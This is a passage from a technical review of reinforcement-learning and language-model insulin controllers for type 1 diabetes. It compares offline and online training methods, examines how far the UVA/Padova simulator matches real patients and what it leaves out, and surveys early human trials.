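Even these figures are too low for a real patient, because they leave out the ten-day check that Fox and colleagues run after every round. The checks would add 500 days to the transfer method, for a total of about four years. Skipping them would save that time but leave no way to choose a safe version. A patient might not need all 50 rounds, though, since the copied policy already beat PID in most runs after 200 days of fine-tuning.

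Zhu and colleagues need much less experience from the target patient. They intend the 1,500 days of general training for the simulator and consider only the 30 days of personal training suitable for a clinic. Their learner's task is also easier than in Fox and colleagues' work, because it doesn't include dosing for meals.

The 1,500 days may be an underestimate. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues write that the general policy reached its best time in range after 1.3 million training steps. If each step is one five-minute dosing decision, as their algorithm suggests, those steps span about 12 years, while 1,500 days would contain only 432,000 steps. This makes the total of 1,530 days unreliable but doesn't affect the 30 days.

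Thirty days is also long enough for the learner to lose its general records. Its memory holds 5,000 records, and a patient produces 288 a day. If the memory stays that size, it will contain only the new patient's data after about 17 days. Those days may include few or no lows, which would leave the learner with few or no examples of overdoses to train on while it adapts to the patient.

### Learning from another controller's records

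Emerson and colleagues avoid this early experimentation by training policies offline. They let a PID controller treat each of the simulator's 30 virtual patients, recorded 100,000 readings and doses at three-minute intervals, and trained a separate policy for each patient on that data. The policy sets only basal insulin, while a calculator determines the meal boluses.

Emerson and colleagues added random variation to the basal doses and a 10% error to the carbohydrate estimates so that the record would cover more than PID's usual doses. Doing this in a person would also be a mild form of experimentation.

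They compared three offline algorithms. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only doses similar to those in the record. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for doses the record doesn't contain. The third, TD3-BC, penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded doses. A run fails here if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL:

| | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Failed runs |
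|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Online learner | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC kept blood glucose in range for 53 minutes a day longer than PID did, without causing more low blood glucose. Children gained the most, with their time in range rising from 54.2% to 60.1% and their time below range falling from 1.7% to 0.3%.

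The learned policies received an estimate of the carbohydrate not yet absorbed, which the PID formula doesn't use. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that this extra input may explain some of this gain. Retraining TD3-BC without it would show how much.

TD3-BC needed 50,000 samples, or about 100 days of data, to beat PID. With 10,000 samples, or three weeks, its time in range was poor. These counts are fairly accurate because Emerson and colleagues left the algorithms' settings at their published values. Tuning them would have required trial runs on the patient, which are not included in the 208 days.

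The PID controller did need such trial runs, since the team searched for the best gains for each patient over ten-day tests. To find out how much this tuning mattered, they also trained TD3-BC on records from the PID settings that ranked twentieth. It spent 3.9 points more time in range than that weaker controller and 4.7 points less time below range. But compared with TD3-BC trained on the best PID settings, it spent 13.2 points less time in range and 8.1 points more below range. It was therefore still unsafe, as these results imply roughly two hours a day below 70 mg/dL, about twice the clinical limit.

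TD3-BC also lost as much as 7.3 percentage points of time in range when the sensor dropped out for up to half an hour, once or twice a day. Emerson and colleagues had filled the gaps in the record with the target glucose value, which the policy couldn't distinguish from a real reading. Marking these readings as missing might avoid much of the loss.

### How imitation limits a dose

TD3-BC chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

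$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

where $a$ is the dose in the record and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the estimated reward. The first term favors doses with a high estimated reward. The second is the imitation term, which grows with the square of the distance from the recorded dose.

Suppose the record shows a dose of 1 unit, and the critic wrongly estimates that every further unit adds one point of reward. Without the imitation term, the policy would give the largest dose available. With it, the policy chooses the dose $d$ that maximizes $\lambda d - (d-1)^2$, which is $1 + \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the critic's mistake adds a quarter of a unit, which lowers virtual adult 1's glucose by 9 mg/dL. If $\lambda$ is 4, the mistake adds 2 units and lowers glucose by 71 mg/dL.

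The imitation term keeps the policy close to the recorded doses whether or not those doses were good, which helps explain why the weaker PID controller produced a weaker policy. It also penalizes a dose half a unit above the recorded one as much as a dose half a unit below it, so any extra caution about low blood glucose has to come from the estimated reward.

### Was the online learner treated fairly?

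The online learner's 34.9% is far below the 72.7% that Fox and colleagues report for nearly the same algorithm. The tests used different meals, but that may not explain the whole gap, because PID's scores differ by only ten points between the two papers.

Testing the last version of the learner instead of the best one probably explains much of the gap. The effect of the amount of training is harder to judge. Emerson and colleagues write in their methods that each algorithm trained on 100,000 samples, or 208 days of data. Elsewhere they write only that the online learner trained "for the full duration", and their abstract says that online learning needs much more data than the offline methods used. If the online learner also had 208 days, its failure rate is no surprise, since Fox and colleagues found that learning from scratch stayed dangerous for far longer. The result would then confirm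 that 208 days is too short for learning from scratch, but it wouldn't show how well online learning does with enough time.

The online learner also began with an untrained network, so the comparison doesn't apply to transfer. A fairer test would start the online learner on the same 208 days of PID records, let it continue online, and compare it with an offline policy retrained on the same schedule.

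Emerson and colleagues write that 100 days is less than a tenth of the data online methods need to beat PID, citing the papers that the 7,000-day and 1,530-day figures come from. This advantage in data mostly disappears if we count only days on the target patient. Transfer needed about 200 of those days, and Zhu and colleagues used 30, although they never compared their controller with PID.

The main benefit of offline learning is that it makes the days of data collection safer. For those 100 days the patient has a working PID controller, and nobody receives a dose from a half-trained network. This advantage over online learning shrinks if the policy keeps adapting. Emerson and colleagues suggest retraining it periodically on data collected while it is in control. The patient would then be exposed to each version's mistakes until the next retraining, which amounts to online learning in large,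 slow steps. But engineers could test every new version before release, which they can't do when a policy changes every few minutes.

### Using the records of real patients

Beolet and colleagues object that simulated records with added noise may be a poor guide to real ones. As employees of Diabeloop, they had access to real records and trained on those of 100 users of the company's DBLG1 system, with an average of 284 days each. These records contain some natural variation because users occasionally change a suggested bolus, give one themselves or adjust the system's settings.

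They still tested the policies in a simulator. TD3-BC kept virtual patients in range 74.4% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the existing controller, and reduced time below range from 3.6% to 2.7%. CQL did badly, leaving patients below range 9.9% of the time, although it had the fewest lows of any method in the work of Emerson and colleagues. The best offline algorithm evidently depends on the data and the setup. This is a problem because, without a simulator, the obvious way to find out which one works is to try it on a patient.

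Beolet and colleagues have a partial answer, which they used when they personalized the policy for 25 other users. They trained a network to predict the total discounted reward when the reward is 1 for every reading in range and 0 otherwise. If a policy keeps a patient in range a constant share of the time, then

$$Q = \frac{\text{time in range}}{1-\gamma}$$

so with a discount factor of 0.99, an average $Q$ of 70 corresponds to 70% time in range. The same method estimates time above and below range, and nobody has to receive a dose from the new policy.

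Personalization raised estimated time in range by one percentage point on average, and from 38% to 50% for the worst patient. The paper also reports a one-point increase in time below range and no change in time above range, but the three shares must add up to 100%, so these changes can't all be right. The increase in time below range is probably a misprint for a decrease, because the same passage describes every measure as improving. Beolet and colleagues caution that such estimates are more reliable for ranking policies than for giving exact values, so a one-point gain is weak evidence of benefit.

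They conclude that three months of data is enough to personalize a policy. But they used the first quarter of each patient's record for training, the second to build the estimator, the third to choose the best version and the last to test it. With 333 days per patient, the steps before the final test use about 250 days of data.

How researchers prepare the records can matter as much as how many days the records cover. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare had resampled their data into regular intervals. In intensive-care records, when a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same interval, resampling reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases. An insulin change made in response to high glucose could therefore appear to have caused it. In their simulated trial, policies trained on four-hour averages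 scored up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. Pump and sensor records should be less affected because they already come every few minutes.

### Letting patients mark their own records

Designers usually choose the goal for a policy learned from records. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* describes PAINT, a method that lets patients change it. The patient draws a line beneath past glucose readings, high where control was close to what they want and low where it wasn't. A network learns to predict the line from the readings and doses, then labels the rest of the record. The labels become the reward.

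To keep a badly drawn line from producing a dangerous controller, PAINT first trains a policy on Magni risk alone. It then retrains that policy on the patient's labels with a modified TD3-BC, in which the imitation term measures the distance from the first policy's dose instead of the recorded one. The patient can adjust $\lambda$ with a slider to give the preference more or less influence.

PAINT used 100,000 samples per patient, of which 10,000 had labels. As few as 1,000 labels, or about two days of data, improved on the policy without preferences. The controller met each of three goals (more time in range, less time below range and steadier glucose) better than a PID controller tuned for the same goal. Its overall risk was also lower, except when the goal was less time below range, where the two were nearly equal. These tests used only three virtual patients, and the labels came from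 formulas, which are probably more consistent than people would be.

PAINT still performed well when 80% of the labels had the wrong sign. This is reassuring about safety, but it suggests that the first policy determines most of the dosing and that the patient's wishes have little effect.

In another test, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals, which would counter the delay in insulin's action. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, but the controller gave the extra insulin after the meal instead of before it. The paper suggests that this happened because PID's doses in the records had varied half as much before meals as after them. A policy trained offline can learn to dose ahead of meals only if its records include examples of such dosing.

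### Adapting two settings instead of a network

Another way to reduce the experience a controller needs is to have it learn fewer parameters. Fox and colleagues' policy network has roughly 150,000 adjustable weights, judging by the layer sizes they report. Kashani and colleagues adapt only two parameters in an MPC system developed at the University of Virginia. One scales the constant background insulin, and the other sets how strongly the controller limits additional insulin while earlier doses are still active.

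At the end of each day, the method calculates a risk score from the sensor readings and the number of times the patient had to treat a low. It then updates the pair of settings $\theta$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \Pi\left(\theta_k - \eta\,\hat{g}_k + \xi_k\right)$$

Here $\hat{g}_k$ estimates how the risk changes with each setting, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the result within permitted limits. If risk was lower on days with slightly more background insulin, the update raises the background insulin setting.

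The term $\xi_k$ is a small deliberate variation, which changes direction every day for one setting and every two days for the other. Without it, the settings might barely change from day to day, and the method couldn't estimate their effects. The method therefore still experiments on the patient. Kashani and colleagues prove a bound on the error this leaves in the estimate. Apart from a bias that shrinks the estimated effect, the error is at most

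$$\frac{\sqrt{10}}{2}\,\frac{\nu}{c} + \frac{\sqrt{10}}{4}\,L\,c$$

where $c$ is the size of the variation, $\nu$ the largest day-to-day noise in the risk, and $L$ a measure of how sharply the effect of a setting can change. If the variation is too small, an unusual day drowns out its effect. If it is too large, the estimate describes settings too far from the current ones.

They tested the method on 100 virtual adults whose meals and insulin sensitivity varied. After 17 weeks, the averages were:

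| Settings that adapt | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 1.44% |
| Overall insulin scale only | 67.7% | 0.99% |
| The two new settings | 71.2% | 1.45% |

Time in range had already risen by about two percentage points after four weeks and three after eight. At 17 weeks the gain was 52 minutes a day, almost exactly what TD3-BC gained over PID from 208 days of records. The baselines and virtual patients differ, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, but anyone who proposes a large network should show what the extra weights add.

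An existing method that adapts only the overall insulin scale left time in range almost unchanged but cut time below range by nearly a third. For someone prone to lows, that could be the better result. With the two new settings, time in range also varied slightly more between adults, so some probably gained little. Kashani and colleagues report no count of severe lows, and their virtual patients ate whenever glucose fell below 70 mg/dL.

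A controller that adapts only two bounded settings can't be pushed far in the wrong direction by one bad day, but it also can't learn a habit such as a large breakfast at seven on weekdays, however many months of data it has. Learning PID's three gains has the same limitation. A network could learn such habits, but it needs far more data and can fail in more ways. A sensible compromise might be to let a few settings adapt on the patient and change the network only offline, after testing.

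### Whether years of learning on a patient can be justified

Emerson and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to let a learner control someone's glucose for several years without a guarantee of safety. Frost and colleagues hold that letting a learner try potentially harmful treatments exposes patients to risks that nobody can justify outside a formal trial. The objection is stronger because most commercial systems already meet the 70% target in everyday use, so a patient who agreed to years of trial and error would be giving up a treatment that works.

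Supporters of online learning can reply that patients don't need to start on an untrained network. A pretrained policy would begin with reasonable doses, fixed limits would restrict what it could try, and training on the individual patient could be short. The plan by Zhu and colleagues includes all three.

The reply addresses the years of experience required and the learner's initial ignorance, but not the lack of a safety guarantee. Starting with a safe policy is not enough, because fine-tuning can make it more dangerous, as it did with the copied policies of Fox and colleagues.

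Still, strictly requiring guarantees would rule out offline policies too. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee what their policy will do in a given situation. Of the 50 offline studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three had tested their models prospectively in people. The stronger argument for offline learning is that the policy stays fixed between updates, so others can examine it before anyone depends on it.

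The risk of online learning would be easiest to justify for people whom existing systems serve badly, such as the patient in the work of Beolet and colleagues with an estimated 38% of time in range, because they have the most to gain. But they may also be the least similar to the patients on whom a policy was pretrained, in which case the pretraining would protect them least.

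## Judging what a simulator can show

Years of trial and error on a patient are hard to justify, so a learning controller has to do most of its learning in a simulator, and the evidence for it can be no better than that simulator. Nearly all research on learned insulin dosing uses the UVA/Padova model or a copy of it. The model closely matches the average glucose of real patients, but it is less reliable at low glucose, and its common versions leave out exercise, illness and faulty equipment. It is better at identifying bad controllers than at ranking the rest. Training a policy in the model is riskier than testing one, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors.

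### From a meal to a sensor reading

The model divides the body into compartments, each holding some food, glucose or insulin, and calculates how fast each amount changes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the full equations. Without the ones for glucagon, they contain 13 state variables:

| Part of the model | State variables | Number |
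|---|---|---|
| Stomach and gut | Solid food, liquid food, glucose in the intestine | 3 |
| Glucose in the body | In plasma and fast-exchanging tissue, in slower tissue | 2 |
| Insulin under the skin | Two forms, one of which has to break up before it is absorbed fully | 2 |
| Insulin in the body | In plasma, in the liver | 2 |
| Delayed insulin effects | One on tissue, two in sequence on the liver | 3 |
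| Sensor site | Glucose in the fluid under the skin | 1 |

The central equation adds up everything that enters and leaves the plasma:

$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = \text{EGP} + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t$$

Here $G_p$ is the glucose in plasma. The liver and kidneys release glucose at the rate EGP, and the gut supplies it at the rate $R_a$. The brain and red blood cells use it at the rate $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys excrete it at the rate $E$ once it passes a threshold. The last two terms are the exchange with slower tissue, which holds the amount $G_t$ and takes up more glucose when insulin is active.

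Insulin from the pump passes through two compartments under the skin before it reaches the plasma. After a further delay, it increases glucose uptake in the tissue and reduces glucose release from the liver. Together, these steps cause the delay that makes insulin so hard to dose.

A virtual patient is a list of values for the model's parameters. The original version has 26 free parameters (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). The most important set how strongly insulin acts on the liver and tissue. To create a new patient, the software draws a list at random from a distribution that preserves the correlations between parameters.

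That distribution came from 204 healthy people, not people with diabetes, as Visentin (2016) explains in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*. The participants ate a meal containing a glucose tracer while researchers infused two more tracers into their blood. The tracers showed how much glucose came from the gut and how much from the liver, which ordinary glucose readings can't separate. To represent type 1 diabetes, the developers then replaced the simulated pancreas with injected insulin and changed some of the averages. They assumed that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults and that adolescents are less sensitive.

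Results for virtual children rest on weaker evidence than results for adults. Kovatchev and colleagues write that the model reproduced glucose records from real children in a clinical trial, but give no figures for how closely it matched them.

### Three versions and a copy

| Version | What it added | Claimed range of validity |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 300 virtual patients, with models of sensor error and pump delivery | One meal |
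| 2013 | Glucagon, stronger insulin action at low glucose, removal of implausible virtual patients | One meal |
| 2018 | Insulin sensitivity that changes during the day, the early-morning rise in glucose, newer insulins and sensor errors | One day |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the 2008 version that January as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of closed-loop controllers. In April it allowed a human trial of a controller that the team had tested only in simulation. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody had since used animals to design such algorithms. However, *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* tested an MPC controller in rats, arguing that simulated scenarios can't cover every disturbance.

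Papers on learned controllers, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, often describe the simulator as FDA-approved. Kovatchev and colleagues, who built it, called that description premature and said the FDA had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments. They also warned that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people.

According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the FDA accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only. The software can run many meals in a row, but they write that the results would not be realistic, because a patient's parameters never change. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* describes how Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the range to one day. The usual ten-day test of a learned controller exceeds that range, and years of simulated training exceed it by much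 more.

Most learning papers use Simglucose, an open-source Python copy of the proprietary simulator. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the proprietary software requires algorithms to run inside Simulink, a MATLAB tool, which is awkward for machine learning. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* notes that the commercial version 3.2 comes with 30 patients by default, the same number as Simglucose. The two differ in their equations, and the commercial version uses those from 2013. Fox and colleagues describe Simglucose's state as 13 variables and cite the 2009 paper. This suggests that Simglucose follows the 2008 version, which lacks glucagon and the correction for low glucose.

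Both have far fewer patients than the full population of 300. The original 300 use between 18 and 142 units of insulin a day, but all 30 patients in the copy use less than 71. If 1% of adults in the population are of a certain type, a random sample of ten adults has only about a 10% chance of including one. Since failures tend to cluster in a few difficult patients, a small population can easily miss the ones in whom a controller is most dangerous.

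### How closely the model matches real patients

Visentin tested the 2008 and 2013 versions against 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each adult ate dinner and breakfast in a hospital on two occasions, which gave 96 glucose records. For each record, he gave the same food and insulin to all 100 virtual adults and kept the one whose glucose matched best:

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
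|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 157 mg/dL | 156 mg/dL | 157 mg/dL |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Low readings matched acceptably | n/a | 41% | 86% |

Both versions of the simulator reproduce average and high glucose well. The 2008 version misses nearly half of the low episodes, while the 2013 version reproduces most of them but with durations that are too long. If Simglucose follows the 2008 version, published figures for time below range are probably too low. Real patients spent 1.6 times as long below 70 mg/dL as their virtual matches did. Multiplying the 1.98% that Fox and colleagues report for PID by that ratio gives about 3.2%, much closer to the clinical limit of 4%. This correction is rough because the size of the error may depend on the controller.

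The model has almost no data behind it at extremely low glucose. Dalla Man and colleagues checked the 2013 correction on 32 people whose glucose researchers lowered to 50 mg/dL, but the thresholds for catastrophic failure in reinforcement learning papers range from 39 down to 5 mg/dL. In the model, the brain and red blood cells keep using glucose at the same rate however little is left, which can't be true of a person. The 2008 version also lacks the body's own release of glucagon, which would slow the fall, and it understates insulin's effect at low glucose. These last two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger at 10 mg/dL, so deep lows could be too common or too rare in that version.

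The evidence for the glucagon model is weaker. Dalla Man and colleagues assessed the model of injected glucagon on 11 adults in a trial of a dual-hormone pump, and they acknowledge that constantly changing insulin made glucagon's effect hard to isolate. Any simulation of a dual-hormone controller that relies on these equations is subject to the same uncertainty.

Visentin's matching method was also lenient, because it could match nearly any record to at least one of 100 virtual adults. Such a match doesn't show that a virtual patient behaves like one real person over time, and Visentin found that no single virtual adult could match both the dinner and the breakfast of the same person. A controller that personalizes itself over months depends on that consistency between meals and days.

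He then fitted the model to 141 longer records from 47 people. The fit was poor until he let both food absorption and insulin sensitivity differ between meals. With those changes, the model explained 96% of the variation in glucose on average. But he had adjusted the parameters to each record after the fact, which is easier than predicting glucose under doses the person has not yet received. He also removed the hours when participants exercised, because the simulator does not model exercise.

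### Exercise after a meal bolus

The simulator does not model exercise, which is a serious omission because exercise can turn a dose that was right at lunch into an overdose an hour later. Suppose virtual adult 1 eats 60 g of carbohydrate at a glucose of 144 mg/dL and receives the 6.05 units of insulin that cover it. In the simulator, glucose rises, then falls and settles near 144 mg/dL.

A real person with the same needs might go cycling an hour after the meal. By the straight-line estimate, 4.5 units have yet to act, enough to lower glucose by 162 mg/dL. At rest, that effect would be used up in offsetting the remaining food and reversing the rise after the meal. If cycling makes the insulin 50% stronger, glucose falls by a further 81 mg/dL and ends near 63. The 50% figure is illustrative, since the effect depends on the person and the ride. The pump can withhold basal insulin, but at 0.6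 units an hour it would need nearly four hours to make up the difference.

A policy trained without exercise does not learn to allow for it. The simulator rewards delivering insulin quickly after a meal. Fox and colleagues' learned controller gave 54.7% of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, compared with 47.3% for a PID controller that received meal announcements. If the person then started exercising, a slower controller would still have some of that insulin in the pump. The early dosing that helps the learned controller outperform PID in simulation could therefore cause more lows in active people.

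Further learning on the patient would only partly solve this. If the controller can't detect exercise, it will learn a compromise that gives too much insulin on active days and too little on inactive days.

Some simulators include exercise. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* describes one whose virtual patients are based on records of 20 people with type 1 diabetes, taken during meals and aerobic activity.

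### Other things the common versions leave out

**Stress and illness.** Stress hormones can raise glucose without any food. Fox and colleagues' controller must infer meals from glucose, and in its training every large rise came from food or from too little insulin. Suppose stress raises virtual adult 1 from 140 to 200 mg/dL for an hour, and the policy gives 3 units as if the patient had eaten. When the stress passes, glucose returns to 140 by itself, and the insulin then lowers it toward 33 mg/dL. An infection can raise insulin needs for days. A learner that adapts to the higher doses may keep giving them after the patient recovers.

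**Changing insulin sensitivity.** *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that with fixed parameters, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A policy can learn that curve once and never need to check it again. In data from 20 people, Visentin found seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, which was lowest at breakfast on average. A policy that learned one fixed level could give too little insulin at breakfast and too much at dinner. If sensitivity were 30% higher than expected, the 6.05-unit bolus would lower virtual adult 1's glucose by an extra 65 mg/dL. Some researchers, including Zhu and colleagues and Kashani and colleagues, add this variation themselves.

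The tube or needle of an infusion set, which carries insulin under the skin, can leak or block while the pump still records a full dose. If only 15% of the insulin gets through, the patient needs almost seven times the usual recorded dose for the same effect. An online learner could estimate that the patient barely responds to insulin and raise its doses. The raised dose becomes dangerous once someone replaces the set, because it then arrives in full.

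In the open-source copy of the simulator, virtual patients don't eat in response to low glucose. A real person at 60 mg/dL might eat 15 g of sugar, which would raise virtual adult 1's glucose by 54 mg/dL, to 114. The rise would look like the start of a meal to a policy that has never encountered such a rescue. If the policy gave the 1.5 units of insulin that would cover 15 g, it would cancel the treatment and send glucose back to 60.

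Designers could reduce all of these errors by adding the missing events to the simulator and giving the controller relevant information, such as heart rate or a button the user presses after treating low blood glucose. Adding only the events would make the policy more cautious, but its doses would still depend on guesses about when those events occur.

### Rejecting, comparing and training

The omissions matter least when researchers use a simulator to reject bad controllers. Ordinary life is harder than the simulation in most respects, so there is little reason to test a controller in people if it overdoses virtual patients on quiet days. Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous in people. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a faulty pump emptying its entire 300-unit reservoir at full speed. A highly insulin-sensitive virtual patient who started at 110 mg/dL fell to 70 mg/dL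 in 37.5 minutes, while one with low sensitivity took more than two hours. Such results help designers decide how fast an alarm has to work.

Rejecting a controller because it does badly in a simulator can still be a mistake. A controller that causes occasional mild lows might be acceptable for people who eat when they feel a low coming, but do badly with virtual patients who never eat to treat one.

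Comparing controllers is harder because the simulator's errors may favor one over another. Zhu and colleagues remark that the simulator overstates the benefit of treatment. The overstatement is probably greater for learned controllers than for PID, because the simulated patient's body never changes and learned controllers can fit their doses to it in much more detail. A lead of a few percentage points in time in range is therefore weak evidence that the learned controller would also do better in people.

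Some comparisons depend less on the details of human physiology, such as Frost and colleagues' comparison of policies trained on original and resampled records. They changed the simulator so that the time between treatment decisions varied at random, and trained an online policy in it to stand in for a competent clinician. They then trained other policies on the records from this simulated clinician, either unchanged, divided into ten-minute steps, or averaged over two or four hours.

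Only the policies trained on unchanged records consistently increased time in range and reduced the share of runs that ended early because of extreme glucose. Even the ten-minute records usually gave no improvement, although they left out no information. Frost and colleagues suspect this is because the conversion turns one two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, each of which adds a chance of error.

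A simulator suits this comparison because it provides the true outcome of every policy, which historical records can't. The pattern was very similar in a simple navigation game, so it does not depend on the glucose equations. The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, because clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse, whereas the timing of decisions in the study did not depend on the patient's condition.

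The third use, training, depends most on the model's accuracy. An engineer who tunes three PID gains can exploit a simulator's errors only slightly, but training can adjust a network's 150,000 weights to exploit any error that raises the reward. This probably happened with Adolescent 2, the virtual patient whose controller learned to give no insulin. None of the model's 13 variables represents ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin and can kill within days. In the simulator, ten days without insulin therefore caused only high glucose, and training produced a policy that could be fatal in a person.

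Researchers can guard against simulator errors by training a policy in one simulator and testing it in another that a different team built from different data. A policy that relies on an error in the first simulator should do worse in the second. The failures on unseen virtual patients in Kwon and colleagues' tests suggest that performance can drop sharply even within one simulator.

There is also some evidence that an imperfect simulator is better than none. In his 2020 doctoral thesis, Ian Fox reports that for one adult, training online in an imperfect simulator worked better than offline learning. A plausible reason is that even a faulty simulator shows roughly what happens after an overdose, while a record of competent treatment may contain no overdoses. One adult is too few to show how large the simulator's errors can be before the advantage disappears.

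### A simulator with exercise, illness and faulty devices

In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that includes many of the missing events. It uses a different set of glucose equations, which cover physical activity, and adds illness, day-to-day changes in insulin sensitivity, leaking infusion sets and drifting sensors. They used it to create 212 three-day test tasks. In one, a patient takes a bolus for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises.

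Li and colleagues used the tasks to test a new kind of controller, a general-purpose language model that operates the pump. Once an hour, the model reviews the sensor readings, past doses and its own written notes about the patient, then chooses an action. Its weights stay fixed, so it adapts only through the notes. In the main test, it was not told about meals, exercise or illness. They compared it with OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm, which made a decision every 15 minutes.

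The score runs from 0 to 100. Half of it is the share of time between 72 and 144 mg/dL, a narrower range than the usual one, 35% reflects how little time glucose spends below 70, and 15% reflects how steady it is:

| Controller | Score | Time from 72 to 144 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6% |
| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0% |
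| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0% |

The best model kept glucose in the narrow range for about 43 minutes a day longer than OpenAPS, but the other four did worse than OpenAPS. Better dosing may not explain the whole gain, because the language model could also check the sensor against a finger-prick meter and give the patient sugar, whereas Li and colleagues describe OpenAPS as adjusting only insulin.

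Those extra actions mattered in one task, where a nine-year-old girl skipped breakfast after her bolus while her sensor read too high. The model requested a meter check, which showed 50 mg/dL when the sensor showed about 94. It gave her 12 g of sugar, and the next morning it requested another check because of the sensor's earlier error. She spent 3.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS.

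In a separate test, Li and colleagues measured how much the notes helped six virtual patients over seven days. The score was 71.1 when they erased the notes every night and 74.4 when they kept them. It rose to 78.7 when the model also reviewed each day and wrote a plan for the next. Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL in these runs. They ran each condition only once per patient, so some of the difference could be chance, but a gain within a week is notable because network-based learners need months or years.

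The notes did not always help. In another task, a virtual adolescent's infusion set leaked repeatedly, letting only 15% of her insulin through. The model replaced the set after almost 13 hours, which restored delivery. When the leak returned on each of the next two days, it attributed the problem to food or changing insulin needs and did not replace the set again. It requested 60 boluses over the three days. She had no lows, but she spent only 10.7% of the time between 72 and 144 mg/dL, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS.

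Telling the controller about meals and other events improved its score far more than letting it act more often. In a different task with a leaking infusion set, these reports raised the score from 55 to 98, and in a task with exercise, from 82 to 98. Without the reports, acting every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only 10.5 and 3.7 points, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that missing information limits these controllers more than slow decisions do, which a simulator without leaks or exercise could not have shown.

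Adding more events to a simulator does not by itself make it more accurate. The designers chose how often an infusion set leaks, how far a sensor drifts and how clearly a patient reports these problems, and different choices could change the ranking of controllers that are only two points apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their simulator and real physiology limits how far their results apply to patients. They plan to simulate individual patients from real sensor and pump records, then check each simulation against records not used to build it.

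## Moving from simulation to people

After simulators have screened out bad controllers, only tests in people can show that a promising one is safe. In a few early tests, reinforcement learning systems have recommended insulin doses to hospital doctors and to patients at home, and researchers in Virginia designed a trial in which one would deliver boluses through a pump. But a non-exhaustive search of news, trial registries and journals up to December 6, 2026 found no study in which a reinforcement learning controller ran a pump unsupervised while still learning.

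### Who set the dose, and when the system learned

A human study provides evidence about online learning only if the system kept learning during use. Whether a person approved the doses also matters, because that person may have stopped the worst ones.

| System | How it learned | Learned during use? | Who or what set the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital advisor for type 2 diabetes | Reinforcement learning | No | Doctors, who could reject its advice |
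| Neural-network copy of MPC | Imitation | No | The pump, in a hotel |
| Bolus-priming system | Reinforcement learning | Apparently not | The pump, in a hotel and then at home with remote monitoring |
| ABBA, an advisor for people who inject insulin | Reinforcement learning | Yes | The patient |
| Adaptive artificial pancreas | Periodic changes to a few settings | Yes | The pump, with clinicians and patients reviewing the changes |

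None of these systems combines reinforcement learning, learning during use and control of a pump. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched medical databases up to July 24, 2026. They found seven randomized trials of AI insulin dosing and describe none of the seven systems as using reinforcement learning.

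### A hospital trial with doctors in charge

The best-documented human test of reinforcement learning for insulin involved type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The team trained a network to predict how a patient's glucose would change, then trained a dosing policy on the simulated patients this network produced. A second training term kept the policy close to the doses doctors had given, much like the imitation term in TD3-BC. The network's predictions were rough, with an average error of about 38 mg/dL.

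Before the trial, Wang and colleagues checked the policy in three steps:

1. They compared its doses for 40 past patients with those of 15 doctors, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The policy was off by 1.18 units on average, junior doctors by 1.46 and senior doctors by 0.95.
2. At a second hospital, experts compared its plans with the treating doctors' plans without knowing which was which. They preferred the policy's plan about 65% of the time.
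3. Doctors reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside of 20 current patients, and used the ones they accepted.

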